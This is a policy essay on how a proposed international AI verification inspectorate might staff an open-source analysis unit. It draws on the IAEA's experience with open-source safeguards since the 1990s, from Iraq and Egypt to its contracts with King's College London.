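# An open-source analysis unit inside an international AI verification body

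## What an open-source unit does and why AI agreements might need one

An open-source unit is a team of analysts inside an international inspection body who collect and study information that anyone can lawfully obtain, whether free or for sale. Their sources include news reports, company filings, government tenders, scientific papers, job advertisements and commercial satellite images. The term is unrelated to open-source software. The unit's main task is to help the body judge whether states have reported everything an agreement requires.

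No international body yet verifies an agreement on AI, but governments and researchers have begun to propose one, called the inspectorate here. Its inspectors could visit a site that a state had reported and check the number of machines there against the paperwork. As in arms control, though, the visit would give them no information about sites the state had left out, so they would need another way to find out where to look.

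### Correct and complete

A declaration is a state's formal report to the inspectorate about its own sites, AI chips or training runs. AI chips are specialised processors that run AI models, and a training run is the long computation that produces a model. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the agreement covers. Undeclared activity is anything a state did not report although the agreement required it to.

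Suppose a state declares three data centres with 20,000 AI chips in each, and inspectors visit all three and count 60,000 chips. The declaration is correct, but if the state also runs a fourth data centre in another province, the declaration is incomplete, and counting chips at the first three will not reveal it. The open-source unit's job would be to find leads to undeclared sites, such as a local newspaper story about a new electrical substation, or an advertisement for computing engineers in a town where the state has declared nothing. A lead is not proof, since the site might serve banks or a video service, but the inspectorate could use it to question the state, or to request a visit if the agreement allows one.

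Completeness is the harder of the two to establish. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of checking AI agreements. Finding one undeclared data centre shows that a declaration is incomplete, but a search that finds nothing may only mean that the searchers looked in the wrong places. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material to peaceful uses, applies the same two tests to their declarations, and its analysts have searched open sources for gaps in them since the 1990s.

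*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the US policy research organisation RAND, divides the verification of AI rules along similar lines. For declared uses of computing power, a verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the verifier has to confirm that known data centres are not doing unreported work, and that nobody has hidden a data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. An open-source unit could contribute most to the search for hidden sites and chips. It could do much less to detect unreported computation inside a known data centre, because that computation changes little that an outsider can see.

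### What a state might have to declare

What counts as undeclared depends on what the agreement covers, which is not yet settled. Most proposals start from computing power because chips and buildings are physical things that inspectors can count. Baker and colleagues confine their study to "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how to locate chips and then how to show that no training run exceeds an agreed amount of computation. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would also restrict the scale of training. Proposals like these provide a basis for a short list of things that states might have to report and the traces each tends to leave in public.

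| What a state might declare | Public traces | What the traces leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Building and environmental permits, grid connections, construction tenders, local news, satellite images | What the machines inside compute, and sometimes whether they include AI chips at all |
| Stocks of AI chips | Filings by sellers and buyers, trade statistics, procurement notices, court cases about smuggling | Where the chips are now, after resale or shipment through another country |
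| Large training runs | Papers, technical reports, model releases, job advertisements | Any run about which the developer publishes nothing |

Data centres leave the most evidence for open-source analysts to find, because building one takes land, a great deal of electricity and many contractors. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, describes data centres and their power sources as "visible physical infrastructure" and says an agreement could require logs of their use once they are identified. A training run can leave less evidence, because it may need only an existing building and staff who keep quiet about it.

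Chips fall somewhere between, and recent events have made them harder to track. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own supply, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The more China relies on domestic chips, the less analysts can learn from American sales figures and the more they must depend on Chinese company filings and tenders. The same report covers new US restrictions of 16 November on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. If a company in one country trains a model on machines in another, an agreement has to specify which state declares the run. Otherwise, an analyst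 who finds such an arrangement cannot tell whether anyone has broken a rule.

A state could also make a training run harder to detect by splitting it across small sites, which draw less power and less press attention and so leave fainter traces of the kinds listed in the table. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and that a state breaking an agreement would have reason to spread its work in this way. Harack and colleagues make the same pessimistic assumption and conclude that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

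### Where matters stand in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official proposal for an inspectorate. The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN member states to explore "creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross certain capability thresholds.

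Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries, and the statement remains open to more. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, and that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement. Its only mention of verification is the phrase "enable verification", so governments still have to negotiate whether the institution would have inspectors, let alone analysts.

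Separately, China announced a dialogue on AI with the United States as an outcome of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, at first without a matching American statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Both governments confirmed it after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts, which differ slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised an exchange "in November 2026". Both texts also provide for a channel for the governments to alert each other to AI incidents.

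The channel is not a verification arrangement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it or what notice each side would owe the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Even then, each side would choose what to pass on, and nobody would check whether it had passed on everything. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a comment article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, concluded that the channel "does nothing to verify, standardise or include".

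Expectations for the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November were modest. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiators would draft them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*,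 2026).

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. None of these accounts mentions a formal session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. The leaders may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. An inspectorate that includes both powers therefore looks distant, though the September statement shows that a group of middle-sized states would consider building one.

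### How the verification studies treat open sources

Researchers have gone further than governments, partly because they think the means of verification determine which agreements are possible. Harack and colleagues compare states without verification to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who miss a mutually beneficial deal because neither can trust the other to keep it. War on the Rocks cites the 1963 nuclear test ban as an example. It left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive verification.

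Open sources play a minor part in this literature. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside AI chips, and two rely on devices that inspectors attach to the hardware (taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use). The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information among the "less robust mechanisms" that could supplement these layers.

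Harack and colleagues reach a similar judgement with a different argument. They distinguish cooperative methods, in which a state helps demonstrate its own compliance, from unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations. Unilateral methods can show broadly what a state is doing, such as investing in computing and power. But they are "of limited use" for checking rules about what the computers do, because outsiders cannot reliably find that out.

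Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and the supply chain that makes them "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They expect covert data centres to be difficult to find, but say the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor because few companies make AI chips. They would still watch data centres, but with less confidence in the result. The newest of the studies is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November with Chinese and Western authors. It sorts verification into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and its abstract does not single out open-source work.

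If these rankings are right, an inspectorate would need an open-source unit more in the first years of an agreement than in a mature system. Once the system matured, chip tracking could make the search for hidden buildings less important, and hardware that reports its own use could monitor what the chips were doing. But much of that hardware does not yet exist in a trustworthy form. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they cover need years of research before anyone could use them, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. An inspectorate that opened soon would have to rely on site visits, what people told it, and what it could read.

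Chip tracking also depends on a complete first inventory. Scher and Thiergart's method is to locate all the chips at one moment, either from states' own reports and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories, and to track them from then on. Factory monitoring cannot account for chips sold before it began, so the first inventory of those chips rests largely on declarations, and a state that means to cheat would leave some out. Old filings, tenders and customs cases are among the few records an outsider could use to check that inventory.

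Public evidence is also easier for others to check, which matters more to an international body than to a single government. According to Baker and colleagues, one weakness of national intelligence is that third parties find it hard to verify. A state that bases an accusation on intercepted messages can seldom show them to everyone. An analyst who relies on a published tender and a purchased photograph can show both to all the member states, including the accused one, and invite them to check. But the accused state can read the same sources, and may learn from them what to stop publishing.

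Somebody has to gather even supplementary evidence, check it and decide when it justifies a question to a government. The inspectorate has three main options. It could employ its own analysts, as the IAEA does. It could contract with outside researchers at universities, institutes or commercial firms. Or it could leave the collecting to states and the public, and only judge what they send in. Many states have intelligence services and some have satellites, and members of the public might pool their findings in an open database.

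## The case for the body's own analysts: how the IAEA built its open-source work

The IAEA has employed its own open-source analysts since the 1990s, and most of the case for doing the same in an AI inspectorate comes from its experience. Supporters argue that staff are allowed to see the confidential material that states and inspectors supply, so they can compare it with public information. Staff can also follow one state for years and remember what earlier evidence showed. Supporters add that staff answer to all the member states, whereas a contractor has other clients and an intelligence service serves one government.

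The strongest argument for in-house analysts is their access to confidential material. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2009), in *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA Department of Safeguards*, describe the IAEA as in a "unique position" to compare what states declare and what inspectors find with what appears in public. Suppose a published tender shows that a university wants to buy 4,000 AI chips. An outside researcher could not tell whether the state had reported them, but an analyst on the inspectorate's staff could look up the declaration. If the chips are missing from it, the tender is a lead, and if they are listed, it is slight evidence that the declaration is honest. Supporters of in-house work assume that the agreement would restrict declarations to the inspectorate's own staff, in which case no contractor could lawfully make that check.

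### What Iraq changed

Before 1991 the IAEA evaluated states by comparing the nuclear material they declared with what inspectors counted and measured at the declared facilities. Mayhew (2021), in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, likens these evaluations to a balance sheet between declarations and inspections. The wording of the published conclusion hardly changed from year to year.

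After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors working under a UN Security Council resolution found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had worked on several ways to enrich uranium and had separated plutonium on a laboratory scale. By one estimate that Mayhew cites, it could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993. According to the IAEA's own history, *Staying Ahead of the Game* (IAEA, 2007), the programme centred on a site that its inspectors had been visiting routinely to check declared material. In its annual report for 1991, the IAEA admitted that a state could break its agreement without detection because of "limitations in the information available to the Agency".

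Two more cases followed quickly. In 1992 the IAEA's checks on North Korea's first declaration indicated that the country had reprocessed more nuclear fuel than it had reported, and American satellite images pointed to a waste store. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and told the IAEA that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons before joining. With the government's cooperation, inspectors reconstructed the programme's history.

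Open-source analysis exposed none of the three programmes. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's after a war, measurements and national satellite imagery revealed the gap in North Korea's account, and South Africa voluntarily disclosed its past programme. The cases show why the IAEA had to look beyond states' declarations, but not that analysts reading newspapers and journals would have found any of these programmes.

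In February 1992 the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the IAEA, affirmed that the standard inspection agreement covered everything a state should have declared, including anything it had left out. In December 1993 the IAEA's staff, known as the secretariat, began a review called Programme 93+2. According to the IAEA Bulletin, one of the review's primary objectives was to improve the agency's ability to detect undeclared material and activities. In June 1995 the Board accepted the measures that existing agreements allowed, including a fuller evaluation of open sources. Measures that needed new legal authority went into the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts an Additional Protocol has to report much more about its nuclear industry and research and admit inspectors to more places.

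The IAEA's open-source work began slightly before the Protocol and did not depend on it. Costantini and Hill (2001), in *Information collection strategies to support strengthened safeguards*, date its formal start to the Board's decision of June 1995, after which the agency set up internal structures and procedures for it. In 2009, Barletta and colleagues counted 15 years of continual development, which puts the first steps at about 1994.

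The larger change came in 1997, when the IAEA created a centre of expertise for collecting and analysing information. It placed the centre in the Division of Safeguards Information Technology, which until then had processed states' accounting data and looked after the safeguards department's computers. Managers bought software, built databases, retrained some existing staff and hired people with other analytical skills. Money was short because the IAEA's regular budget had no real growth for 15 years before an increase in 2003, and voluntary support from member states paid for much of the work. The IAEA later added a satellite imagery unit and, in 2004, a nuclear trade unit, after revelations about secret networks that sold nuclear technology. Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues (2021), all IAEA staff, describe how analysis of trade and industrial capability still informs the agency's judgements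 about states.

Barletta and colleagues considered the result "robust", but it had taken those 15 years to build. A similar delay would be a problem for an AI inspectorate, which would need open sources most in its first years. It could avoid some of the delay by copying the IAEA's methods, but it would still have to recruit analysts who understood both data centres and the countries they were studying.

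### From the morning's news to a judgement about a state

Barletta and colleagues describe the daily routine as it stood in 2009. Search procedures filtered thousands of items from many sources, and analysts read the hundreds that remained. They put the most urgent in an e-mail newsletter, the "SGIM Open Source Daily Highlights" (SGIM was the division's abbreviation), which went out widely within the safeguards department. They also sent individual colleagues items relevant to their work. Useful items went into the Open Source Information System (OSIS), an internal database that all safeguards staff could search.

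*Collection, Analysis, and Dissemination of Open Source News and Analysis for Safeguards* (Khaled, Reed and colleagues, 2014) describes the IAEA section that handled news. The section drew on subscription services, news aggregators and a list of specialised sources. Its analysts assessed each item for accuracy, bias and relevance, and passed on that assessment with the item. An outside partner had written the software that managed the incoming news.

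The analysts compiled more than 100 "State files" a year from this stock. Each file held background on a country's politics, economy, laws and security, along with scientific and technical material on its nuclear activities. The files were mainly meant to support State evaluation, the IAEA's regular, usually annual, review of everything it knows about a state.

In state evaluation, IAEA staff combine public and confidential information from the state's own reports, inspectors' findings, and open and other sources. They then assess whether the state's declared programme is internally consistent. For example, they check whether its production, imports and stocks of nuclear material fit the uses it describes, and whether its research and equipment purchases match its declarations. They record their findings in an internal report that builds on the previous one. A high-level committee from several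 departments reviews the report and decides what the IAEA will conclude about that state for the year.

The organisation of this work has become more formal since 2009. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and other threats, the IAEA refocused in 2010 on tying State evaluation to inspections for every state. *Enabling Collaborative Analysis* (Eldridge, 2014) reported that by then each state had a State Evaluation Group, with members chosen for their knowledge of particular data, such as accounting records, environmental samples or open sources. The IAEA was building these groups a secure "electronic State file" to hold all the relevant data in one place. An IAEA chart of the groups shows a country officer in the lead, two to five members from the divisions that carry out inspections, and one or two from information management. The open-source specialist is thus one member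 of a small team led by the inspection side.

Open sources had two further uses in 2009. One was to check Additional Protocol declarations, parts of which cover research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, or plans for future facilities. An inspector with a radiation detector has little to measure there, so the check depends largely on publications, company information and trade records. The closest equivalents in an AI agreement would be planned data centres and chips on order. The other use was to support inspections. Analysts assembled material on a site before a visit and helped interpret what the inspectors found there.

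Egypt is the clearest published example of the whole process. In 2004 IAEA staff examined documents published by current and former officials of the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority and saw signs of undeclared activities. According to the magazine Arms Control Today, the IAEA raised the matter with Egypt that September and then carried out several inspections. Its February 2005 report listed, among other undeclared items, 67 kg of an imported uranium compound, 3 kg of uranium metal and experiments in three laboratories. Egypt replied that its work was peaceful and that it and the IAEA had "differing interpretations" of Egypt's obligations.

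Anyone could have read those documents, but they became evidence of a breach only when somebody compared them with what Egypt had reported, which an outsider could not have done. One case cannot show how often the method succeeds, but it does show that comparing open sources with confidential data can work as supporters say. Baute's *Introduction to the JNMM Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information* goes further and calls both kinds of information "undisputable contributors" to the IAEA's conclusions, particularly on completeness. Baute was on the IAEA's staff when he wrote it, so his judgement is informed but hardly neutral.

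### Too much to read, and too little to prove

Barletta and colleagues describe several difficulties. The amount of material was already overwhelming in 2009 and was growing, in more languages and formats each year. Common search engines reached only a small fraction of it, so the IAEA paid for subscription databases and bought software to find pages that the search engines had missed. There were too few people to translate everything worth translating, and machine translation was still under evaluation. Analysts also had to allow for bias and misinformation in their sources. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, report that the IAEA now uses machine learning to process large collections of publications and satellite images when it checks declarations for completeness. That should help with volume, but misleading documents can still lead to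 wrong conclusions, however quickly they are processed.

A state that wants to hide something can also control much of what analysts see. *Open Source Analysis in support to the identification of possible undeclared nuclear activities* (Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi, 2018) lists the methods. A government can manage what its scientists publish or invent a legitimate purpose for the work. It can hide a building inside another secure site, or divide purchases among several suppliers and middlemen. An AI developer could use most of these methods too. Unlike outsiders, staff analysts can check a cover story against inspection results, but only for sites that inspectors have visited.

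The hardest problem is how to interpret a search that finds nothing. Barletta and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Pabian and colleagues analyse it closely. When the IAEA reports "no indication" of undeclared activity, it has run some checks, found nothing, and judged that further checks would also find nothing. This is an inductive inference, so its conclusion is probable at best. To know how probable, analysts would need to know which traces a hidden activity leaves, how reliably each tool detects them, and how much of the territory and literature they have searched.

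Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a hidden site, and that a search would pick up traces of such a site half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.95). If the search would pick up traces nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 1 per cent (0.01 divided by 0.91). Pabian and colleagues say the true detection rate for open-source analysis is still unknown. But the IAEA does have a catalogue, called the physical model, of the traces that each nuclear technology tends to leave. An AI inspectorate would have to write its own from scratch.

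The IAEA reaches its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, only for states that have accepted an Additional Protocol. According to Mayhew, it typically needs four to ten years to reach that conclusion for the first time, and must then reaffirm it every year. It had reached the conclusion for 70 states in 2017.

### Which tasks need the confidential file

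IAEA staff did all these tasks, but outsiders might have been able to do some of them. The table sorts the tasks by whether they require confidential information.

| Task | Needs confidential data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and reading the news | No | The items are public, and general search terms are enough |
| Translating articles and papers | No | The translator needs only the text and some technical vocabulary |
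| Compiling background on a state | No | Laws, politics, company records and scientific papers are public |
| Choosing items for the daily digest | Partly | An editor who knows the open questions chooses better |
| Tracing procurement networks | Partly | Some of the evidence comes from states' own reports of refused exports |
| Checking a declaration | Yes | The analyst has to compare public information with the declaration itself |
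| Preparing a visit | Yes | The plan draws on earlier findings and reveals where the inspectors have doubts |
| State evaluation | Yes | It combines declarations, inspection results and public information |

Reading, translating and compiling probably take up most of the hours, and analysts can do all three without seeing a state's declaration. Pabian and colleagues showed how much can be done without one. Starting from a single Iranian news report, they used commercial satellite images, some of them free on Google Earth, to locate a nuclear waste facility near Anarak, Iran. They also found a small new ore-processing plant close to a mine that contained uranium along with copper, nickel and other metals. They could say only that the plant was "potentially of safeguards relevance". Someone with access to Iran's file would have to determine whether Iran should have reported it, or already had.

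The IAEA has never reserved all its open-source work for permanent staff. King's College London's *Served as a consultant to the IAEA on open source research* records that one of the college's academics advised the agency on open-source research from 2001 to 2007, when the centre was still new.

The IAEA lets outsiders handle some confidential evidence. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths to collect tiny particles of nuclear material. The agency's own laboratory codes and screens these samples, presumably to hide their origin, then sends them to laboratories in member states. In 2007 that network had 14 laboratories, including the IAEA's own, in eight countries. Open-source questions are harder to disguise. If an inspectorate asks a contractor for every electricity permit in one province since 2025, the contractor learns which province it is worried about.

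The legal argument is also weaker than it first appears. The negotiators of an AI agreement would decide who may see declarations, and they could allow named contractors to do so under strict conditions. They may well choose not to, because a declaration might include the layout of a data centre or the names of its customers, and companies would press their governments to limit who sees such details. In that case, only staff could compare open-source findings with declarations, plan visits and make the final evaluation. Confidentiality is a reason to do those tasks in-house, but not to employ permanent staff to monitor the news.

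### Memory

Barletta and colleagues also argue that analysts cannot judge a state credibly without following how it has changed. An issue that looks irrelevant or settled today may prove to be a serious oversight if nobody assesses new information against the old. This continuity matters as much for public information as for confidential information. For example, an analyst may remember that a company announced a large purchase of AI chips and then never mentioned them again, although each document looked unremarkable when it appeared.

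An inspectorate that employs its own analysts can still lose them. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended in 2005 that the State Department work with the IAEA to correct personnel practices that made it harder to recruit and keep critical safeguards staff. Much of the IAEA's institutional knowledge is in its records. Each State evaluation builds on the one before, and OSIS keeps the public items that analysts selected. An inspectorate could own such an archive even if contractors filled it. But an archive contains only what somebody thought worth saving, and a newcomer may not know why a predecessor dismissed a lead. In 2009 Barletta and colleagues still considered this problem unsolved, and said that the IAEA would need new ways to store its evaluations so that staff could reassess them later.

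### Answering to every member

One strong piece of evidence supports the claim that staff serve all members. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States justified going to war partly with falsified information. The IAEA examined that information and quickly concluded that it was "not authentic", as Mayhew recounts. A contractor dependent on American funding might have hesitated to contradict the agency's most powerful member on a question of war.

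The IAEA depends on American money too. GAO calculated in 2024 that in 2022 the United States had paid $105 million towards a regular budget of about $418 million, plus $31 million in cash and other assistance for safeguards. Some governments doubt that the secretariat is neutral in practice. A dispute over the IAEA's State-level methods broke out in 2012, and some members feared that political considerations would influence its conclusions. From October 2013 the IAEA consulted its members for much of a year, and even some of the more vocal critics then welcomed its long explanatory document. But in October 2014, after the document had gone to the Board, the Russian governor, Grigory Berdennikov, complained that members had to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He warned that the secretariat could turn into a supranational body that collected and analysed intelligence.

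The IAEA has maintained that most of its information comes from states and its own inspections. Its web page *Information collection and evaluation* says that information from third parties, such as other governments, is a very small part of the total, and that staff validate it and corroborate it with other evidence. Director General Yukiya Amano said in 2019 that the agency took no information at face value, and that it asked the state for clarification when a report seemed broadly credible.

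Mayhew cites the Iraq episode as evidence that the Russian fear is unfounded, but it shows only that staff could recognise false documents and were willing to say so. Berdennikov's complaint was about selection, which other members cannot judge if they never see what the analysts rejected.

Egypt is a harder test, because the criticism came from Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department. *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt, 2009) examined a leaked, restricted annual report for 2008. That report showed that Egypt had found further unreported nuclear material after the report of February 2005, and that samples taken in 2007 and 2008 contained particles of highly enriched uranium whose source the IAEA had not identified. The IAEA had not told the Board about either promptly, yet it described the issues from 2005 as "no longer outstanding". Goldschmidt saw no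 grounds to accuse Egypt of deliberate concealment, but he criticised the secretariat for seeming reluctant to report its findings fully, promptly and explicitly, which he said undermined its credibility.

The Egyptian investigation is the best evidence for in-house comparison, but it does little to show that in-house work serves every member equally. When analysts find a discrepancy, senior officials decide how much to tell the members, and those officials have to keep working with the government concerned. Outside researchers could have published what they found in the Egyptian documents immediately, although they could not have known about the uranium particles.

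An AI inspectorate could reduce the problem by showing its members the public evidence behind each question it asks a state, and withholding only the declaration that staff compared it with. Members could then examine at least part of the selection themselves.

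## The case for contracting outside researchers

An inspectorate could contract universities, research institutes and commercial firms to do much of its open-source reading, translating and compiling, and keep a small staff of its own to compare the results with the confidential file.

One reason to contract outside researchers is that the work needs a wide range of skills. One month the inspectorate might want someone who reads Korean procurement notices, and the next an engineer who knows which transformers a large data centre requires. Neither would have enough to do in a permanent post. The IAEA has dealt with this problem by commissioning expertise one report at a time. *UK Safeguards Support Programme* (Holmes and Tushingham, 2017) describes a series of "Manufacturing Base Reports" that King's College London researched from open sources. Each report covered the makers, uses and controls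 of one technology that could help a nuclear weapons programme, and who might start producing it. The researchers finished 14 in the year to March 2015 and eight in the following year. An AI inspectorate could commission similar reports on advanced memory chips or liquid cooling, and would not have to keep the specialists afterwards.

Outside researchers can also publish, which exposes their work to criticism. Ian Stewart, who managed the trade research at King's, wrote with two colleagues about automated processing of open-source information in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management's *Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information Analysis* (2018), whose editors had every paper peer reviewed. But IAEA staff published in the same issue, so contractors are not the only ones who can be open about their methods. Contractors would have a clearer advantage if they could publish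 findings, because other researchers and the country concerned could then correct a mistaken report about a data centre before the inspectorate relied on it. The IAEA's arrangements with King's do not seem to have allowed this. The British annual reports give the number of country studies that King's supplied but do not name the countries.

Supporters also expect contractors to be faster, because they have already hired and trained their analysts. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which the Security Council created in December 1999 to inspect Iraq, could not enter the country until November 2002 and bought analysis while it waited. By 2001 it had received an independent study of what open sources revealed about Iraq's weapons capabilities since the previous inspectors left in 1998, and it was seeking more reviews, particularly of non-English sources. By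 May 2002 it had hired a French research institute to review French, European and Middle Eastern sources in particular, and had extended a contract with the Monterey Institute, an American college, to supply material continuously (UNMOVIC, 2002).

UNMOVIC's experience shows that contractors can start work before inspectors have access. It is weaker evidence that their work was accurate, because the invasion of March 2003 ended the inspections after less than four months, leaving little time to test the contractors' reviews against what inspectors saw.

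An inspectorate can also bring an existing team in-house. The IAEA built its analysis of nuclear trade this way. Baute recalls that it was "quite easy" to start, because the agency's Iraq office already had a team that had reviewed the country's import contracts, and the safeguards department took that team over. An AI inspectorate would have no such team in-house, so it would have to recruit one from an institute or pay the institute for its work.

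### How the IAEA gets outside help

Much of the IAEA's outside help comes through Member State Support Programmes, in which a government or the European Commission gives the safeguards department money, tools, training or people outside the regular budget. According to the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, which covers 2021 to 2024, there are 24 of these programmes. The IAEA starts by writing a task proposal. The British programme, for example, compares each proposal with the country's capabilities and priorities, then accepts or declines it. If it accepts, it finds someone to do the work, often a company or a university.

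According to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012–2013*, the regular budget paid for most routine open-source collection and analysis. The agency turned to member states for new tools, a wider range of sources and better analytical methods. The document listed 13 current open-source tasks, shared among ten countries and the European Commission. Japan and South Korea provided information, and France was helping to build a system for monitoring scientific literature. The United States provided a consultant and also paid for training in analytical skills through voluntary contributions.

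As part of the Commission's contribution, its Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, had agreed to release the Rapid News Service, a program that worked with the centre's European Media Monitor to select news and build newsletters. The IAEA was trying it out to produce its daily digest more quickly. The World Health Organization (WHO) also uses the centre's media-monitoring technology to look for signs of disease outbreaks, so a public laboratory can supply the same basic tool to more than one international body.

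By 2012, the IAEA relied on outsiders much more to extend its open-source work than to run it day to day. An inspectorate that also contracted out the daily work would go further than the IAEA did.

### Two centres at King's College London

The nearest precedent for contracting out collection itself is the work of two regional centres that the UK financed at King's. According to the IAEA's plan for 2012–2013, they covered the Middle East and East Asia. Barletta and colleagues mention regional collection centres as one way the IAEA reached sources in more languages. King's began developing the first centre in November 2001, and the second started work in 2003. In April 2008 both moved to new tasks with a wider set of products.

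Each centre sent the IAEA a monthly collection of abstracts from publications in English and in its region's languages. The table shows what else the centres delivered in two years, according to Holmes and Tushingham and the UK Support Programme's *UK Safeguards Support for the IAEA*. The latter names King's as the contractor for both centres in 2011/12.

| Centre and year (April to March) | Country profiles | Special reports | Political updates |
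|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 2011/12 | 5 updated | 1 | 6 |
| East Asia, 2011/12 | 3 updated, 1 new | 1 | 6 |
| Middle East, 2015/16 | 4 updated | 1 | 6 |
| East Asia, 2015/16 | 4 updated | 1 | Several |

The output was steady but small. The two centres produced nine profiles in 2011/12, whereas the IAEA's analysts were compiling more than 100 State files a year in 2009. Even if a profile took as much work as a file, King's would have supplied less than a tenth of the total.

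Two choices by the IAEA suggest that it valued the work. The UK offered the agency an annual voluntary contribution for satellite images and equipment, and in January 2012 the IAEA asked to use the money for open-source collection instead. In October 2015, when the UK offered a choice between images and work by King's, the agency chose King's. These choices are evidence of what the agency preferred among the gifts on offer, but not of whether the centres' reports ever changed a conclusion about a state, which would be a better measure of their worth.

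The arrangement has also lasted. National Nuclear Laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards* records that both centres ran throughout 2016–2021, and the later edition lists them as still running in March 2024, more than 22 years after the first centre began. Neither edition names the contractor in its entry on the centres, so King's is confirmed as the supplier only for an earlier period.

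The cost of the centres is less clear. The British programme gave over £5 million in money and services to more than 35 tasks in the three years to March 2024. That is roughly £50,000 per task per year, but the tasks included laboratory analysis, training courses and specialists posted to Vienna, so the average is a poor guide to the price of a collection centre. The IAEA also paid for part of the East Asia work through a separate contract with King's.

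### Work that depends on the inside

Two other British contracts went less smoothly because the contractors needed material only the IAEA could provide. In June 2011 Tessella, a British technology consultancy, took part in a workshop on how a state might acquire material for a weapon. It agreed to review techniques for combining different kinds of information into a measure of likelihood. It began with several mathematical theories, then had to stop and wait for the IAEA to send sample data. By March 2012 the agency had almost finished its own method, which relied less on numbers, and Tessella adapted its work to fit that method.

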